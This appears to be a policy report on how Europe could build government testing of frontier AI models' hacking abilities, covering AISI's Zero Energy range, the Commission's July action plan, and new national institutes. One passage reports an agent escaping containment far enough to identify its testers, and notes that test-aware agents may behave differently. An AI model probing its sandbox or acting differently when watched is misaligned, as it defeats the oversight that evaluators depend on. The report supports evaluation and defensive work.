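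| Shared testing | Governments run tests together or divide them up | Provide skilled staff, secure facilities and some tests of its own, and read the full records |
| Mutual recognition | Each side accepts the other's results if they meet agreed standards | Help set the standards, inspect the other side's methods, repeat a sample of tests and reject poor results |
| Full duplication | The region tests every important model itself | Everything, including getting access to every closed model |

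Relying entirely on an ally's evaluation is cheap and may be enough for general advice about patching. It becomes risky when a region has to decide whether its own power grid can withstand attacks that use a particular model, because the ally has probably not tested that.

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, combining AISI's cyber range, The Last Ones, with ExploitBench, which CAISI had already used on GLM-5.2. Shared testing gives staff practice and adds a second set of tests, without adding 27 places from which a model could leak. If the model is closed, shared testing still needs the developer's consent and possibly the US government's.

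The US and the EU have committed to seek a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, and the German Marshall Fund proposes building a transatlantic working group on frontier AI around that agreement. The two sides could begin by accepting each other's measurements, such as how often a particular version of a model completed a particular cyber range. But Europe would need to be able to inspect the American methods, which is difficult if the tests are classified and CAISI publishes nothing.

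Fully duplicating another government's evaluations is the most expensive option, and it requires access to the models as well as money. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, focuses on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would cost so much. Even if Europe built its own frontier models, it would still need access to American models to test them.

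Shared testing looks like the best choice for closed models with serious hacking ability, with the region's own tests of open-weight models alongside it. Most of the benefit of a second opinion comes from one capable partner with different tests, and a region that takes part keeps the skills it would need if the partnership ended. Even a region that leaves most testing to an ally should be able to:

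- run a published hacking test on an open-weight model and get a similar result;
- read the full record of an agent's run and spot cheating or a fault in the test;
- keep an agent contained while testing it;
- maintain at least one private test based on software or industrial equipment that matters locally;
- receive secret findings from an ally and act on them within days;
- repeat a sample of the ally's tests on a closed model, under an access agreement made in advance.

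## Building European testing capacity, June to December 2026

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. No EU agency appears to have published anything comparable, although the Commission, Germany and others had been working since June to build their own testing capacity. Zero Energy required skilled staff, a purpose-built test environment, computing power, a secure facility and access to the models, which gives an idea of how much the European efforts need.

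### What AISI's Zero Energy test took

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It belongs to a series of harder ranges the institute built after Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it the first time the institute used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian the institute had expected the range to last much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

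The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research networks, with automatic protection on individual machines and a dedicated computer for administrators. The model starts with a connection but no login details, and AISI tells it only its goal, which is to gain administrative control of the research network.

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Success rates therefore don't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw both models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's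 earlier ranges.

Several things made the attack easier. The safeguards were disabled, there were no human defenders, and the machines lacked the latest patches. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that should have stood in the way. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise".

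The misconfiguration probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed. But because of it, the test gives little evidence about whether a model could get into such a network from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That floor applies to what the models can do, not how often they would succeed against real companies. Zero Energy is unlike most real networks because it is small and has no cloud services, real users or old software.

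The NCSC published advice alongside the results. In it, Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Help Net Security reported that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Network owners can act on that judgement more easily than on a score, and the NCSC could publish it immediately because it had worked with AISI from the design stage.

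At the median prices, the 23 completed Astra runs would have cost about $6,700, so a European institute could easily afford the computing. The range would be harder to get. AISI has the biggest testing team of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), and it still needed SpecterOps's help to build Zero Energy. A European institute without range builders could hire a firm too. Testing the models with their safeguards off would also require OpenAI's permission, which the institute could not buy.

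A European institute would also have to keep building new test ranges. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so it would about double during five months of construction. A team that sets a range's difficulty on the first day therefore has to plan for models much more capable than any it can test at the time. The Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, so AISI already needs a harder range to measure further progress.

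### The July action plan

The European Commission published its action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. The plan is a communication, a policy paper without legal force, so it creates no new duties for developers. It includes four measures that affect testing.

| Measure | Due | What it would supply | What it would not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | 2027 | Staff and test methods for judging a model's risks | A right to test any model |
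| Criteria for third-party evaluators | No date given | A common standard for who is qualified | Staff or equipment |
| Blueprint for structured access | End of 2026 | A procedure for getting models for defensive use | A duty on developers to follow it |
| Secure testing platform | End of 2026 | Test environments and a secure facility | Models, tools or money to run them |

The evaluation capacity comes closest to a European AISI. The Commission will issue a call for organisations to set it up, and the capacity's work must include cybersecurity. Its staff would measure what models can do, check whether developers' safeguards work and give early warning of new risks, but they would not certify models.

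Developers that follow the EU's code of practice need independent outside evaluators, and the Commission wants the new body to offer them a European option. This could give European testers access without a legal dispute, but developers would choose their evaluators and may prefer ones they already know. The AI Office could also appoint the body's staff as its experts and use its legal powers to get access, but it is uncertain how far those powers cover unreleased models.

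The Commission has also given the body two roles that may conflict: helping developers comply with the AI Act and supporting the AI Office, which can fine them. The AI Office would see an outside evaluator's report in any case, but developers might speak less openly to testers who work closely with their regulator. AISI doesn't have this problem, because it has no regulatory powers and none of its partners in government can fine a developer under a law like the AI Act.

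The criteria for evaluators could help indirectly, since a European security company might invest in a testing team once it knew what the team would need to qualify. Much depends on how the Commission defines independence, because a strict definition could exclude many of the people who have tested an unreleased model.

The blueprint will cover defensive-use access for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and set out the security standards they would have to meet. The Commission also wants developers to tell it early about planned access programmes, and organisations with access to share what they learn. If Anthropic had followed such guidance in April, European agencies might have heard about Project Glasswing before the public did.

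The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. Joint buying could lower the price of models already for sale, but it would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave to nobody outside the US.

ENISA will control who can use the testing platform and combine the results. To save time, the Commission wants to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. The Commission hopes companies will contribute test environments, and may give them combined results in return.

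The platform could be one of the plan's more useful contributions to evaluating models' risks, although the Commission does not intend it for that purpose. It will simulate networks in sectors such as energy, finance and health, and with some changes it could probably be used to measure how well a model attacks them. Europe could also offer AISI use of the platform in exchange for help.

In early December it was still too soon to expect the evaluation capacity to be ready. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, were still building the platform in early October, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is unclear whether they had finished it by December, or whether the Commission had completed the blueprint.

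### The AI Office, the Joint Research Centre and ENISA

Until the evaluation capacity exists, the EU has to rely on existing bodies. The AI Office uses a consortium made up of two French consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE. The consortium mainly supplies staff. Consultancies can often recruit faster than a public body with fixed pay scales, and LNE knows how to run repeatable measurements.

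The consortium does not provide access to models, which has to come from the AI Office's legal powers or a developer's consent. It could also conflict with the Commission's rules on independence, because large consultancies often help clients use models from the companies they would be testing. A developer that disliked a test result might object to those ties.

The JRC supplies computers and secure facilities. It already has a testing platform that the Commission may upgrade, and it runs open-weight models on its own machines. A secure facility used for hacking tests has to contain the model as well as keep outsiders out.

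In April, AISI reported that an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, had identified the institute by name from inside a sealed-off environment on AISI's research platform, despite countermeasures. The agent also worked out who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Such a leak could compromise the test results as well as secrecy, because an agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently. AISI has since used frontier models to look for faults in its platform. The JRC has not said publicly how well its computers would contain a capable agent.

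European teams can reuse some of AISI's work. In June the institute began releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations, and it later published Transect, a free tool that helps testers follow what an agent did. These tools save months of programming, but someone still has to set them up securely and recognise when a result looks wrong.

Some model access comes through ENISA, which by October had advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Stanciuc. The Google access is new. It is not clear which Google model ENISA received, or whether ENISA may evaluate any of the three companies' models. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was reportedly for defence only.

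The agency may also be short of time. The Commission gave it a role in five of the plan's first six key actions. Besides the blueprint and the platform, these include advice on AI-powered attacks, better handling of software flaws and a campaign to repair open-source software used in critical infrastructure. This work could make Europe safer, but none of it requires ENISA to measure what an attacker could do with a new model. If the agency has to choose, it will probably put its duties to network owners first.

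### The German and French institutes

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June to set up an AI safety and security institute. The government said it would at first be virtual, built around existing staff at the BSI, which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which covers safety. This core team was reportedly working by early August, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

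The arrangement gives Germany some staff immediately, but the institute began with people from two regulators, although the government wants it to be purely scientific. Interest groups have argued for a clear separation from both agencies so that developers will trust the institute. The BSI has said that the institute will do no regulatory work. That may reassure developers somewhat, but they will probably also want to know whether testers return to regulatory jobs afterwards.

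The institute's mandate is still undecided. The council seems to have been thinking mainly of cybersecurity. The government later promised to widen the work in a second phase to include the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. Some proposals would add chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and loss of control over AI systems. A small team might do none of this well if it tried to do it all at once. AISI covers several of these fields, but it has far more people.

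Pay is another open question. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, which could give it more freedom to set salaries than an ordinary agency has. Without that freedom, it may struggle to hire people who can earn much more at the companies whose models they would be testing.

The government has not decided where the institute will be permanently based either, which could matter a good deal for recruitment and relations with developers. AISI hired early leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, both within easy reach of its London base, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco, close to several leading developers.

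AISI's early history shows how fast such an institute can grow. By February 2024, less than a year after the government announced its forerunner, it had added 23 researchers since October 2023 and begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers. It now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about $80 million a year. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

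If the German institute grew at the same rate as AISI from August 2026, it could have a useful team by mid-2027. That would be a good result for an institute without a permanent legal form, a location or a settled approach to pay. AISI started with advantages that Germany lacks, including £100 million of public money and promises of access from three leading companies.

France's institute, INESIA, dates from early 2025 and coordinates existing organisations, including ANSSI (the cybersecurity agency), Inria (the computer science institute) and LNE. Like the German core team, it can draw on experienced people without waiting to recruit them. AISI has had a partnership with Inria since February 2024, so they have had time to build working relationships.

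LNE therefore works for both INESIA and the AI Office, and its staff can't do both jobs at the same time. Anyone who adds up the programmes to estimate Europe's testing capacity will count some people twice.

Budgets are also hard to compare, because the Commission gave none for the evaluation capacity in its plan. It did mention €200 million for AI and cybersecurity research by the end of the EU's current budget period, but that money is for developing security technology, not testing models. The plan also estimates that building Europe's own frontier AI would take hundreds of billions of euros. One hundred billion would fund an institute of AISI's size for more than a thousand years. A frontier model and an evaluation institute would do different jobs, but a shortage of public money is a much better reason for lacking the model than for lacking the institute.

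### Practising on Chinese open-weight models

In October EU officials confirmed that ENISA and the JRC were testing Chinese open-weight models. The JRC's work is part of a broader study of capabilities, limitations and risks that also covers leading American and European systems. ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said his agency was testing "a couple" of Chinese models.

JRC staff downloaded the Chinese developers' models and ran them on the Commission's own secure computers, without asking the developers for special access or licences. Once a tester has downloaded a model, no company can withdraw it and no foreign government can easily cut off access.

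In some ways this is better access than AISI gets to closed models. Testers with the weights can inspect a model's internal workings, train away its refusals and repeat a test on exactly the same version months later. They can also keep their test tasks secret from the developer. A new team can practise running an agent, containing it and checking the records, which are several of the minimum abilities that even a heavily dependent region needs.

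The results are also useful in themselves, because European companies use these models. Politico reported that a large German technology company had recently dropped France's Mistral in favour of Chinese open models. European testers can inform such companies of the models' risks without relying on tests by the US government, which is China's rival.

But the EU's programme may give it only limited practice in testing models' hacking ability. A second Commission official said safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests. ENISA's work may be more relevant, though neither body seems to have published its methods or results.

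Open-weight models also trail the closed ones that worried governments most in 2026. In July, AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December the NCSC, citing AISI's work, put it at four to six months.

Applying AISI's 4.7-month doubling time to the July estimate gives a rough measure of what a tester misses:

2^(4 / 4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7 / 4.7) ≈ 2.8

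If the best open model can reliably do hacking tasks that take a person ten hours, the best closed model can do tasks that take about 18 to 28 hours, assuming steady progress.

The gap may sometimes be shorter. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview, so this does not mean that the two models are equally capable.

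The Zero Energy range shows why this gap matters. If open models still lag closed ones by four to seven months, the best open models of early December 2026 should be about as good as closed models from May to early August. GPT-5.6 Sol, from that period, never solved the range. A European team testing the best open model on its own copy of Zero Energy would therefore probably have seen it fail. The team might have concluded that the network was safe from current AI, while AISI had models that broke into it every time. The failure is not certain, because AISI has published no Zero Energy result for Mythos 5, which comes from the same period.

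Given this lag, open models with hacking ability similar to that of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could arrive between January and April 2027. Defenders have roughly until then to prepare. Haigh expects such models sometime in 2027. The EU's evaluation capacity is also due that year, so the first unfiltered model with this ability that its staff test may be one that attackers can also download.

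### The partnership with Canada and Britain

In her State of the Union speech in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced joint work with Canada, Britain and other partners on AI security, early warning, and evaluating and verifying advanced models. She warned that coming models would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*.

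Von der Leyen does not seem to have said who would run the tests, who would pay or which models they would cover. The announcement is still important because Britain has most of what the EU lacks, with experienced staff, working ranges and agreements with several developers at AISI. Canada has less testing experience, but its cyber centre joined Project Glasswing in June and so had access to Anthropic's models for defensive use before ENISA did.

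Most of these governments were already working together in pairs. AISI announced a partnership with Canada's AI safety institute in 2024 and issued a joint statement with Germany on 30 June 2026. Including the EU could save Britain from negotiating with many member states separately, and would give smaller countries without an institute a way to take part.

Expertise is the easiest thing for Britain to share. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up AISI's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. European staff could work in AISI's teams for a few months, or AISI's engineers could help a new institute build its first range. New testers would probably learn more from either than from another set of guidelines.

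Sharing access is much harder. When Britain and the US agreed in April 2024 to test models together, they also planned to share access to models and exchange experts, according to AISI. A similar agreement with the EU would be valuable, but AISI does not own the models it tests, so developers would have to agree before European staff could use them. The US government might also object, as it reportedly did to AISI's own early access in the same month as von der Leyen's speech.

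The partners could start by running the same open-weight model, which needs no new permission from its developer, on an AISI cyber range and on one that imitates a European power grid. They could then exchange the full records to see whether European testers can produce results that AISI trusts. If they can, OpenAI or Anthropic might have more reason to let European testers join a test of a closed model, though neither is known to have agreed to this.
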